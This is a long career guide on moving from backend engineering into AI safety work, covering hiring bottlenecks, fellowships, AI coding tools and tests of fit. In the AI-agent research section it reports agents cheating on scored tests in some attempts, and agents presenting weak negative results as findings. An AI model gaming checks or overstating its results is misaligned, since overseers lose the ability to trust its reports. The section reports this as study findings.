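| Distributed systems | A lot at large scale, otherwise little | A lot if the job involves training clusters | Infrastructure teams |
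| Security | Little unless the job includes it | Little unless the job includes it | AI companies and organisations that test models |
| Management | Only with people or projects to lead | Only with people or projects to lead | Growing organisations |
| Experiment design | Little | A lot | Research teams |
| Research taste | Almost none | Some, if the engineer helps choose the questions | Research teams |

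The backend engineer can also keep their job while learning enough machine learning to implement and debug known algorithms, if the estimates of 200 hours or a few months are roughly right. A year of paid machine learning work adds experience in deciding what to try when those algorithms don't help.

Under the break-even rule, delaying the move is worthwhile only if the engineer learns something they wouldn't have learned in a safety job. An engineer who could get hired by a safety research team would probably learn experiment design and research taste faster there than at most companies. But a safety non-profit with ten staff can't teach anyone to run software on thousands of machines or manage a team of eight. The best reason to stay in industry is therefore to gain experience that small safety organisations can't provide. Staying to work in machine learning engineering makes more sense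 for someone who has tried and failed to join a safety research team.

### Two tracks at frontier AI companies

In late-2025 interviews, MATS Research heard that frontier AI companies separate safety research from production implementation. Researchers explore and test new ideas for making models safer. Implementation engineers add the successful ideas to the company's products, where improving a model in one way must not make it worse in others.

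Suppose a researcher finds that some extra training examples make a model refuse dangerous requests more often. An implementation engineer then has to add them to a training process that many other teams rely on. The engineer might find that the model has become worse at coding or has started refusing harmless requests. This work takes senior engineering skill, which people usually develop over years in industry.

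Companies fill these jobs largely from their own engineers, who already know the systems, so the backend engineer could spend three more years becoming senior elsewhere and still lose the job to an internal candidate. Joining the company as a product or infrastructure engineer and transferring later may be more realistic, although the first job would not be safety work and the transfer might never happen. Companies may consider outsiders for the research track if they have specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, or a strong commitment to the company's mission.

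In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had begun a company-wide effort in April to improve its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. The effort included blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, making internal services verify each other's identity, and reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to models or customer data.

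By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work. This was an emergency transfer, not permanent hiring, so it only partly shows how companies fill implementation jobs. It is better evidence that skills carry over, because Anthropic trusted product engineers with this work at short notice. But the engineers already knew Anthropic's systems, an advantage no outsider could have had.

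The two tracks seem to conflict with what Jones wrote in 2021, that he saw no hard distinction between researchers and engineers at Anthropic. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs call each other, and some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models learned. But Anthropic was in its first year, and large companies tend to specialise. Engineers can also take part in research even if a different team puts the results into production. The evidence for a firm separation is limited, because MATS Research interviewed 23 people across companies, non-profits, funders and government, and the finding probably comes from only a few of those interviews.

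### How AI coding systems change both paths

AI coding systems have reduced the value of writing code to someone else's specification. Some teams at frontier AI companies told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years and they were moving towards AI agents that build entire features unaided. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones because they noticed and corrected poor designs in the generated code. Junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite.

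Employers expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more important. These are managers' impressions and forecasts. When a reader asked how well the organisation's 2024 findings had held up, the report's author said he hadn't formally checked but thought they had been right about the general direction.

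Todd uses cash machines to explain why automation can make some skills more valuable. After US banks installed them, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. Tellers spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Employment fell later, when online banking replaced much more of the job. AI could similarly make an engineer who designs and checks systems more productive for some years before it can do that work too. In 2025, Todd was unsure about the future value of coding, even though he thought AI could then handle only about an hour of software work at a time.

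Agents can now handle far longer projects, but they still struggle with judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to rented chips. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

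The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

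Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions their own way, which may have made them less sympathetic to another approach. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with an OpenAI model and different software, nearly all of the same problems appeared.

AI agents do much better when there is a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods and try them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

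For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

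The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison also covered only behaviours that existing tests can measure.

That last point probably explains why the same model did so well in one study and so badly in the other. Chen and colleagues had already chosen the tests and built the system around them. The system hid some test data from the agents, scored their models separately and checked their code for cheating. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Someone who can turn a vague worry about AI into a test that agents can't easily cheat on can now use them as cheap labour to work on it. The backend engineer could already help build such a system, but would need more research experience to choose what it should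 measure.

These results change the value of both paths. A year of backend work spent building features to a clear specification is close to the engineering that agents did for Kirgis and colleagues. A year of machine learning work spent adjusting a training method until a score rises is close to what Chen and colleagues automated. The engineer would probably learn more of lasting value by designing a system and taking responsibility for its failures, or by deciding which experiments a team should run. But if an engineer spends two years learning to do what agents can't, agents may be able to do some of it by the end. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models.

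### Does a junior job still teach what it used to?

Young people are finding it harder to get jobs that teach these skills. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed payroll records for millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

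The cause of the gap is uncertain. Google economists attributed the original August 2025 finding to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The gap has kept widening since rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap.

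The gap has come mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more dismissals. The backend engineer may be only 25 or 26, so they may not easily get a similar job after resigning. Three years of experience should help, but the study groups workers by age, so it can't show how much.

The type of knowledge also seems to matter. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (2026), by the same economists, reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can learn from textbooks. It rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentorship. Jones had described great software engineering as relying on much the same kind of knowledge. If that is right, engineers need the kind of experience that junior jobs used to provide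 almost automatically.

A junior engineer who relies on AI may develop less skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The largest difference was on debugging questions. The AI group was not significantly faster.

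The trial was small, with 26 people in each group according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex, and the task took only about 25 minutes. It can't show what happens over years in a job, where people return to the same code and have to deal with their mistakes. But it does suggest why developers who used AI learned less. According to The Decoder, developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the new library, and working through them apparently helped them understand it. Among those who used AI, the ones who made an effort to understand the code, for example by asking conceptual questions, were better able to keep learning.

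An engineer with three years of experience in late 2026 started work after ChatGPT came out and may have used AI tools for most of their career. When Carey gave his advice in 2019, an engineer with a couple of years at Google had spent them writing and debugging code largely by hand. The same length of experience may now include much less practice, especially for someone who mostly approves AI-written code.

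An engineer can still learn the older skills in a junior job if they have to investigate outages, defend design decisions and review code closely enough to reject some of it. The backend engineer could check whether their job teaches these skills by taking a bug that an AI system has just fixed and trying to explain, without help, why the original code failed.

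## Why organisations report a shortage and reject most applicants

AI safety organisations report that they can't find the people they need, yet they reject almost everyone who applies. According to a review of published hiring evidence from April 2026, many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The reported shortage and the high rejection rates can both be real, because people use the word "shortage" for three different problems.

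An employer may have too few applicants. It may have plenty of applicants but too few above its hiring bar, the standard someone has to meet to be worth hiring. Or it may have reached its supervision capacity, the number of juniors its senior staff can guide without a loss of quality, so it turns away people it would like to hire.

The table shows how each problem would look to a group of employers with ten open posts. The numbers are invented.

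| What is scarce | Applicants | Above the bar | Hired | Rejected | Posts left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| People above the bar | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 996 | 6 |
| Supervisors | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 990 | 0 |

Employers reject about 99% of applicants whether they are short of qualified people or of supervisors, so an engineer would struggle to tell from a rejection email which shortage an employer has. When qualified people are scarce, posts stay open for months, and better training would help fill them. Employers short of supervisors fill every post they can offer, so training more applicants mostly leads to more rejections.

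### How a shortage of supervisors leads to mass rejection

Suppose a small field has ten senior staff who can each supervise three juniors, so it has 30 junior posts. If a third of the juniors leave every year, ten posts open. If 1,000 people apply and 100 are good enough, employers hire ten and reject 90 people who could have done the job.

A recruitment campaign wouldn't help. If it doubled applicants to 2,000, of whom 200 were good enough, employers would still hire ten, and a good applicant's chance of being hired would fall from 10% to 5%. But an eleventh supervisor would add three posts immediately and about one more opening each year after that.

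New supervisors take a long time to train because most start as juniors. If one of the ten people who leave junior posts each year becomes a supervisor, and no supervisors leave, the number of supervisors grows by 10% a year and takes about seven years to double. The field has grown much faster, by about 40% a year according to the estimates of 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Employers must therefore have found experienced people elsewhere, given their supervisors more people to manage, or hired people who needed little guidance.

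That last option also affects the hiring bar. Suppose a supervisor has nine hours a week for guiding others, and a typical junior needs three hours while someone who works almost independently needs one. The supervisor could guide three typical juniors or nine of the more independent people, so the employer has a good reason to wait for independent applicants. Some posts may then stay open while the employer rejects people who would have done well with more guidance. The cause is a shortage of supervisors' time, though from outside it looks like a shortage of talent.

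### What employers told MATS Research

MATS Research has twice interviewed employers about what they need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Carson Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews of between 30 minutes and two hours with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The report keeps the interviewees anonymous and summarises their shared views.

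The interviewers tested a common claim that the field lacked research leaders above all. They found it only partly accurate, because it applied mainly to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

To describe what employers wanted, yams and colleagues sorted people into three types. Connectors develop new ideas about how to make AI safe and work out which experiments would test them. Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and decide what to try next. Amplifiers can follow the research but contribute mostly by managing people and projects. Few people fit only one type, and the differences tend to shrink with experience.

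| Employer | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

The companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced people to work through it. Small organisations usually existed to pursue one founder's idea, so they had little use for a second person with a grand vision, and they often couldn't afford a manager. They strongly needed managers once they had around 20 staff. University groups also wanted iterators most, though they valued connectors more than the companies did. The interviewers had too little information from policy organisations to include them.

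The backend engineer is closest to an iterator. Most iterators had done well in another field, often as fast, productive engineers, but people hired from outside could need six months or more to learn the subject. Organisations often hired amplifiers with little exposure to AI safety, because people can learn to manage in other jobs. Connectors were the hardest to bring in from outside, and the fellowship was attracting more inexperienced ones than employers wanted.

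An Anthropic employee objected in the comments that the order was wrong for their team, which studies how models work internally. They said managers were the team's most important hires and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. They also thought the report undervalued research engineers, and said one of the team's best-known papers would have been impossible without them.

One of the report's contributors replied that a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a field needs fewer managers even when each is worth more. The contributor credited a manager with about half of the team's output, which makes one manager worth two and a half to five other employees. This holds only if the employer can fill the team. Employers can also make management jobs easier to fill. Google DeepMind, for example, had separated managing people from leading research, so one person no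 longer had to be good at both.

In the second study, the 23 interviews from late 2025, employers blamed the shortage of supervisors much more directly. MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, with fewer interviews on policy work. Interviewees said that organisations couldn't take on more juniors even when they had the money, because each senior researcher could guide only a few, so they preferred people who needed little guidance. However, some larger organisations had people available to supervise and still couldn't grow because of internal rules on headcount.

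Employers still mostly wanted iterators in 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. An engineer who had trained for the needs reported in 2024 already could not be sure how long those needs would last.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, gave a similar account on Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*. He called mentorship the field's main bottleneck, but said that 275 people had applied to be mentors in one round of the programme and that MATS had rejected about 80% of them. He said at least 100 of those rejected were good enough, and he passed their names to other fellowships.

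A fellowship that turns away 100 good mentors is probably short of something other than mentors. Organisations may still lack supervisors, partly because guiding a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years. An organisation also needs money, office space and a research plan before it can use another supervisor.

### Full fellowships and empty posts

The April 2026 review, which draws on posts and documents about hiring from roughly the previous three years, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. The September 2025 count found only about 600 people doing technical safety work, so the fellowships may produce three or four graduates in a year for every person who had such a job the year before. Some people will complete more than one fellowship and others will return to a degree, but most of the rest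 can't get jobs in the field unless it grows extremely fast.

Many of these fellowships nevertheless accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their staff see too few applicants who meet their standard. Staff may also overlook some who do. A few programmes get thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Similar-looking programmes can also select for different things, so a rejection from one is weak evidence about an applicant's chances at another.

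The field has 15 to 20 policy fellowships, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships left places empty. Some government jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree, which rules out many applicants regardless of talent.

Posts outside research are harder to fill. Operations and field-building jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Senior jobs, such as head of operations, are the hardest. Employers want experienced people who also care about the organisation's purpose, but tend to find either committed juniors or experienced managers with little interest in AI safety. An organisation without a head of operations may have to put off opening several research posts.

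Research managers are also scarce, although they don't have to be outstanding researchers. So are grantmakers, who decide which organisations and projects a foundation will support. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. People who have done this work write that promising projects go unfunded because grantmaking teams lack the capacity to assess them. Without grants, some organisations that could have hired engineers never start.

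It isn't clear how high the bar for grantmakers has to be. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming an expert in a field first, but one grantmaker took the job straight after graduate school, and another says even junior staff can help. Foundations have also expanded quickly when they wanted to. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same time.

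Of the scarce skills, information security is the closest to what backend engineers already know. Few programmes teach it for AI safety, although AI companies advertise many jobs that require it. This looks more like a shortage of qualified people than of supervisors, but job advertisements don't show how long the posts stay open.

The review is useful mainly for gathering scattered evidence. Its fellowship figures come from research that its author hadn't yet published, and the author had been in the field for only four months. Much of the other evidence comes from MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so the review adds less independent support to the two MATS studies than its long list of sources might suggest.

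### Why a colleague's word counts for more than credentials

If each supervisor has three junior posts, an employer loses a third of a supervisor's capacity to each bad hire, so good information about candidates is very valuable. MATS Research found that employers relied most on having worked with a candidate directly or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, and less on credentials, interviews or even publications.

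This happens because a good CV doesn't distinguish good applicants from the rest very well. Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, 100 are good enough. If a credentials check passes 80 of them and 270 of the others, only 23% of those who pass are good enough. If a trusted colleague had worked with all 1,000 and would recommend 60 of the good ones and 27 of the others, 69% of those recommended would be good enough, even though the colleague would miss more good people than the credentials check.

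A recommendation loses its value if the referee praises everybody. One of the people MATS Research interviewed complained that every professor describes their students as brilliant. If a referee recommends all 1,000 applicants, the employer still has to find the 10% who are good enough. A safety researcher who has supervised several fellows and is known to criticise some of them gives the employer far more useful information.

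Fellowships help employers judge applicants because a mentor sees each fellow's work for months. But employers said that even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They suggested that mentors complete a standard assessment of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. Some wanted four-week work trials instead, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce little research.

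Relying on colleagues' reports puts applicants those colleagues have never met at a disadvantage. A 2026 study of operations hiring, based on seven interviews and one written answer, found that personal connections were the most reliable way to get hired. Hiring managers who had spent their careers inside the field struggled to judge experience in consulting, government or industry. AI-written applications made judging applicants harder still, because a thoughtful cover letter is no longer evidence of the applicant's own thinking.

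The same study found that employers had no common standard for these posts. Some prioritised commitment to the mission and assumed that a newcomer could learn the rest. Others prioritised professional skill and assumed that anyone willing to accept the pay was committed. A candidate could therefore be well above one organisation's standard and below another's.

Kidd advises people in the US who want a technical safety job to move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they will meet the people who make these recommendations. He acknowledges that many can't afford it. The backend engineer may have a cheaper option if a former teammate has joined a safety organisation, because that teammate can describe the engineer's work to an employer.

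### The dispute over "talent gaps"

Effective altruists have argued about this kind of shortage for more than ten years. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (Todd, 2015) encouraged readers to think less about what organisations could do with more money and more about the people they lacked. 80,000 Hours then surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). The leaders said they would pay a lot to keep their recent hires, and many readers took this to mean the organisations urgently wanted more people.

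80,000 Hours tried to correct that impression in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which explained that fields usually lack people with specific skills, so a gap can be a sign that most people can't easily help. It called an organisation "talent constrained" if a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. On that definition, an organisation can be talent constrained and still reject nearly every applicant.

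The article also pointed out that an employer can value its current staff highly and still have good reasons not to recruit, because finding a new person takes time and might fail. Some organisations in the 2018 survey reported that neither money nor skills were holding them back, and 80,000 Hours suggested that management could be the limit instead. Others had recently had so many good applicants for a post that they couldn't identify the best, which is consistent with a shortage of posts.

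Employers can't always solve a shortage by raising pay. Suppose an organisation has ten staff on $100,000 each and has to offer $110,000 to attract an eleventh. If it raises everyone else to $110,000 to be fair, hiring that person costs $210,000 a year. Higher pay also doesn't give supervisors more time.

These clarifications didn't reach everyone. In early 2019, a pseudonymous applicant for effective altruism (EA) jobs published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications, but had received no offers after applying for 20 positions in a year, mostly in research, operations and grantmaking.

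The applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work, and the applicant guessed that searching for posts and checking visa rules roughly doubled that. One research programme rejected them after they had spent 50 hours on its application process. Organisations paid for some of the time in only four cases. So many people had said the movement needed talent that the applicant came to feel it needed capable people and that they weren't one of them.

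A shortage of posts explains the applicant's results at least as well as a lack of ability does. They withdrew from three of the 20 processes and appear to have reached the final stage in five others. One organisation decided not to hire anyone. But these are one person's results, and none of the posts was for a software engineer.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had managed a large hiring round at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the most informative reply. He thought that the available talent was strong but that the foundation's ability to use it was weak. The foundation had rejected many people with impressive CVs, although hiring was one of its main priorities for the year. According to another applicant, many hundreds had applied, and Muehlhauser reports in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that the foundation hired five.

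Muehlhauser still encouraged people to apply. Some of those he hired had said they wouldn't have applied without a personal invitation, so strong candidates were also ruling themselves out. Other people replied with records of the time they had spent looking for work. One spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018, including about 101 on particular applications, and got a research post. They could afford this because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Another spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over five months, plus a week and a half on a paid trial, before finding a job.

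Some commenters pointed out that scientists looking for professorships also spend months on dozens of applications. Others thought the movement had made donating look second-rate and left people with too few respectable alternatives. *Every Forum Post on EA Career Choice & Job Search* (Tristan, 2025) summarises a later post that suggested four options for someone whose career had stalled: gaining skills elsewhere, assisting senior people, taking on useful work that others avoid, and starting projects that nobody else is doing.

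In March 2019, *The career and the community* called "talent-constrained" a very misleading phrase that had left talented graduates without jobs and disillusioned with the movement. The following month, 80,000 Hours added a warning to its 2015 article and both surveys, saying that the term had caused confusion and that naming the skills a problem needed was much more useful.

The complaint came up again in early 2026, when someone started a forum discussion titled *80,000 Hours says we need more people* and asked why well-funded organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were so urgent. The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lacked the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a job required. He added that organisations might not have the capacity to manage more people, even if the problem required them.

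One critic compared the advice to a restaurant advertising a dish all over the city when it has ingredients for only 50 customers. The original poster recalled that technology companies hired quickly during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. They asked why organisations and funders weren't spending more on managers and training if management was the limit.

That question is the strongest part of the criticism. Employers have a partial answer, since managers take years to develop and a team that grows too fast can do worse work. But Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in a year, so some organisations can expand quickly when they make it a priority. The others may be right to grow slowly or may be too cautious, and outsiders have little evidence to judge which.

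### How far to trust what employers report

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of organisations that know each other well. The larger of the MATS studies had only 31 interviewees. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a meeting of effective altruist leaders for its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*. It sent a shorter version to other organisations and got seven replies.

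MATS also has an interest in the answers, because it trains the people it asks employers about and raises money to do so. It has published some findings that go against that interest, such as that demand for juniors is falling and that three-month projects are a weak test of independence. That makes deliberate bias less likely, but its staff still chose which organisations to interview and how to summarise what they heard.

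Employers can say they need staff without first finding the money to hire them. In 2024, some interviewees said they wanted 50 more iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them and one or two connectors, which would mean paying roughly 60 salaries. An advertised post is better evidence of demand, and a post that has stayed open for six months at a competitive salary would be better still.

Existing organisations are also poor judges of which new ones the field needs. A reader of the 2024 study compared asking organisations how many connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a new research idea might found an organisation that later employs a dozen engineers, but no current employer would report a need for that founder.

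Forecasts are even weaker evidence. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, and nobody has formally checked whether their predictions came true. An engineer who plans to spend two years preparing is relying on such a forecast.

Still, the supervision shortage has some support from people describing their own problems. The Anthropic employee was explaining why a team couldn't grow, and Muehlhauser was admitting a weakness in his organisation. Both accounts fit what the 2025 interviewees said. It is reasonable to believe that a lack of supervisors keeps many good applicants from being hired, but nobody knows how many.

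Organisations could settle much of this by publishing how many people apply for each post, how long it stays open, and how many rejected applicants they would have hired with another supervisor. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that they publish the ratio of applicants to hires. Without such figures, a rejected engineer can't tell whether they fell short of the hiring standard or met it but nobody was free to supervise them.

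### What happens to people who complete a fellowship

MATS reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations in the field. A separate count covering several programmes also came to about 80%, although the person who made it gave several reasons to distrust the figure. The true share across all fellowships is probably lower, since short and remote programmes may place fewer people than MATS.

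Earlier fellows competed with far fewer graduates for each post, so the 80% figure is not a reliable guide to the job chances of anyone who gets in from now on. If 80% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 went into safety work, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than the entire field employed in the 2025 count.

The figure also doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, because MATS accepts people who were likely to succeed without it. Its research phase lasted ten weeks in 2024, and yams and colleagues explained that picking applicants who were already 90% of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. Kidd told Haimes that MATS looks for the best people rather than those whose careers it would change most. If 70 of every 100 fellows would have found safety work anyway, the programme added ten, but if only 30 would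 have, it added 50.

A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate. If 60% of them were working in the field two years later, compared with 80% of fellows, the fellowship probably raised the share by about 20 percentage points. This estimate would still be rough, because some of those applicants would have joined another programme. MATS published evidence in 2024 that it had made a significant difference, but Kidd later said it was still hard to see what would have happened without the programme.

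A fellowship could greatly improve one engineer's chances without adding anyone to the field. In the model with ten supervisors, employers hire ten people a year however many fellowships exist, so a fellow who gets a job may take it from another good applicant. The employer still benefits if the mentor's report helps it choose a better person. The field grows when former fellows become supervisors or start organisations that hire, so the 10% of MATS alumni who became founders may matter more than the 80% who found safety work, although some of the founders would probably have started an organisation anyway.

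## How to test fit before and after quitting

An engineer can learn a lot about their fit for safety work before quitting their job. Tests range from a few evenings of work to months of living on savings, so it makes sense to start with the shortest and stop if the results are bad enough.

Suppose the backend engineer is considering spending 200 hours on machine learning and could first try it for a 16-hour weekend. The weekend saves time on average if there is more than an 8% chance that it would put them off for good (16 / 200 = 0.08). One software engineer kept hesitating after an adviser told them to retrain. They expected retraining to take 200 to 500 hours, could barely spare five hours a week, and didn't know whether they would enjoy it. At that pace, retraining would take 40 to 100 weeks, but a weekend might have shown them whether they liked the work.

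### From a few evenings' reading to full-time study

The costs in this table are rough, and they assume the engineer spends $3,000 a month on living expenses.

| Test | Cost | What it measures | Result that should change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and talking to practitioners | About 25 hours | Interest in the problems and in the daily work | The work sounds worse than the current job |
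| Replicating a published result | A weekend | Tolerance for slow, confusing debugging | No wish to carry on afterwards |
| Part-time course | 5 to 10 hours a week for a few months | Whether the interest lasts | Regularly skipping sessions they had time for |
| Applying to open roles | From an hour to 50 hours each | How employers rate them against competitors | An offer, or several rejections for the same reason |
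| Work trial | A few evenings to four weeks | Performance in the actual job | The employer says no for a reason that would take years to fix |
| Fellowship | About three months, often away from a job | Sustained work under a mentor | The mentor wouldn't recommend them for similar work |
| Full-time study | $3,000 a month, plus lost salary | Ability to work without structure | Nothing finished by a date set in advance |

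An adviser at 80,000 Hours suggests reading until you could talk to someone in the field for half an hour and leave them thinking you understand the main problems and a few proposed solutions. The adviser estimates this takes a couple of dozen hours, or about seven weeks at half an hour a day.

Talking to practitioners also helps the engineer avoid unnecessary study. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, features interviews with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler about how they became machine learning engineers. Olsson had seen newcomers take on enormous reading lists before they felt allowed to start. She recommended writing down a study plan and showing it to someone who already does the job, who might say that half or two thirds of it is unnecessary. She also preferred goals with a clear end point, such as implementing a particular algorithm,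 to open-ended ones such as "learn reinforcement learning".

For the weekend test, Ziegler suggested spending a few days trying to replicate a machine learning paper. He said people soon notice whether they find the work really painful, though it frustrates even those who are good at it. How the engineer reacts to being stuck is therefore a better sign of fit than whether their numbers match the paper's. When Ziegler and a housemate reproduced one well-known algorithm, it performed much worse than the reference version until they copied small details, such as how that version converted game images to greyscale. Copying these details helped more than fixing real bugs in their code.

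That advice dates from 2018. An AI agent can now do much of the programming in a replication, so a working replication is weaker evidence of the engineer's fit. The engineer would learn more by debugging part of it by hand, or by having an agent build it and then checking whether the results are believable. The second exercise is probably closer to what research teams need now.

An employer may pay for some of a part-time course. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a manager for a fifth of the working week to learn machine learning that might improve a current project. Some large technology companies also run full-time rotations. A course is a good test of lasting interest but doesn't make a job likely. One research engineer, who helps teach BlueDot Impact's material, gives a rough personal estimate of a 30% chance of getting a job after its course.

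A work trial helps both the engineer and the employer judge fit. In 2016, OpenAI asked Olsson to spend her afternoons and evenings building a programming interface for one of its tools. The trial showed her what the work was like and let OpenAI see how she handled unfamiliar code. An employed engineer could do a trial of that length without resigning if their contract allows outside work.

Full-time study comes last because it costs the most and nobody else has to judge the result. It does test whether someone can work without being given the steps, which matters in research. Olsson advised people to test this where the stakes are lower, such as in a side project or a job that leaves a fifth of the week unplanned. An engineer who can't finish an open-ended project over several months of evenings may have too little time, or may need more structure than independent study provides. Spending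 a week of holiday on the same project would help show which.

### Why applying is a test

Feeling ready is a poor guide to when to apply, though people often wait for it. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he felt underconfident until he had two job offers. Applying can get an engineer a judgement from an employer who has seen other candidates, which a course can't provide. Many AI safety organisations hire in several stages, with paid work tests that staff grade anonymously, so even someone with no contacts in the field can find out how their work compares.

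The tasks also show applicants what the work is like. McKenna, who took the tests for several fellowships, had to write essays about research papers for six applications and enjoyed only one of them. McKenna took this as a sign that safety research might be a poor fit and stopped applying for the time being. That conclusion is sensible for jobs that involve a lot of papers, but the essays aren't a good reason to rule out infrastructure or security work, because they don't test the skills for either.

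Some programmes still ask applicants to write code without AI help. An engineer who has used AI tools every day for three years may fail such a test because they are out of practice. McKenna had a language model write mock tests and found them excellent preparation. An engineer who fails a first test should probably practise for a few weeks and try another before drawing any conclusion about their career.

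Applications can take over a person's free time, as they did for the applicant who spent 50 hours applying to one research programme. The 80,000 Hours adviser suggests using perhaps a quarter of applications for dream jobs, half for the kind of work the person is mainly aiming at, and the rest for safer applications to jobs outside AI safety that would build useful skills. The engineer can also start with employers whose first application stage is short.

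### How much to read into a rejection

Suppose the engineer thinks they have a 20% chance of being above the hiring bar. They apply to a programme that accepts 15% of applicants who are above the bar and 1% of those who are below it. Of 1,000 people like them, 200 are above the bar and 800 below.

The programme accepts 30 of the 200 and eight of the 800, so it rejects 170 people above the bar and 792 below it. The engineer's chance of being above the bar after a rejection is

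170 / (170 + 792) = 18%.

One rejection has lowered their estimate by only two percentage points, because the programme rejects almost everybody. An acceptance is much stronger evidence, since 30 of the 38 people it accepts are above the bar:

30 / (30 + 8) = 79%.

Five rejections count for more if the programmes judge independently. Someone above the bar would fail all five about 44% of the time (0.85⁵), compared with 95% for someone below it (0.99⁵). The estimate falls to

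(0.2 × 0.44) / (0.2 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 10%.

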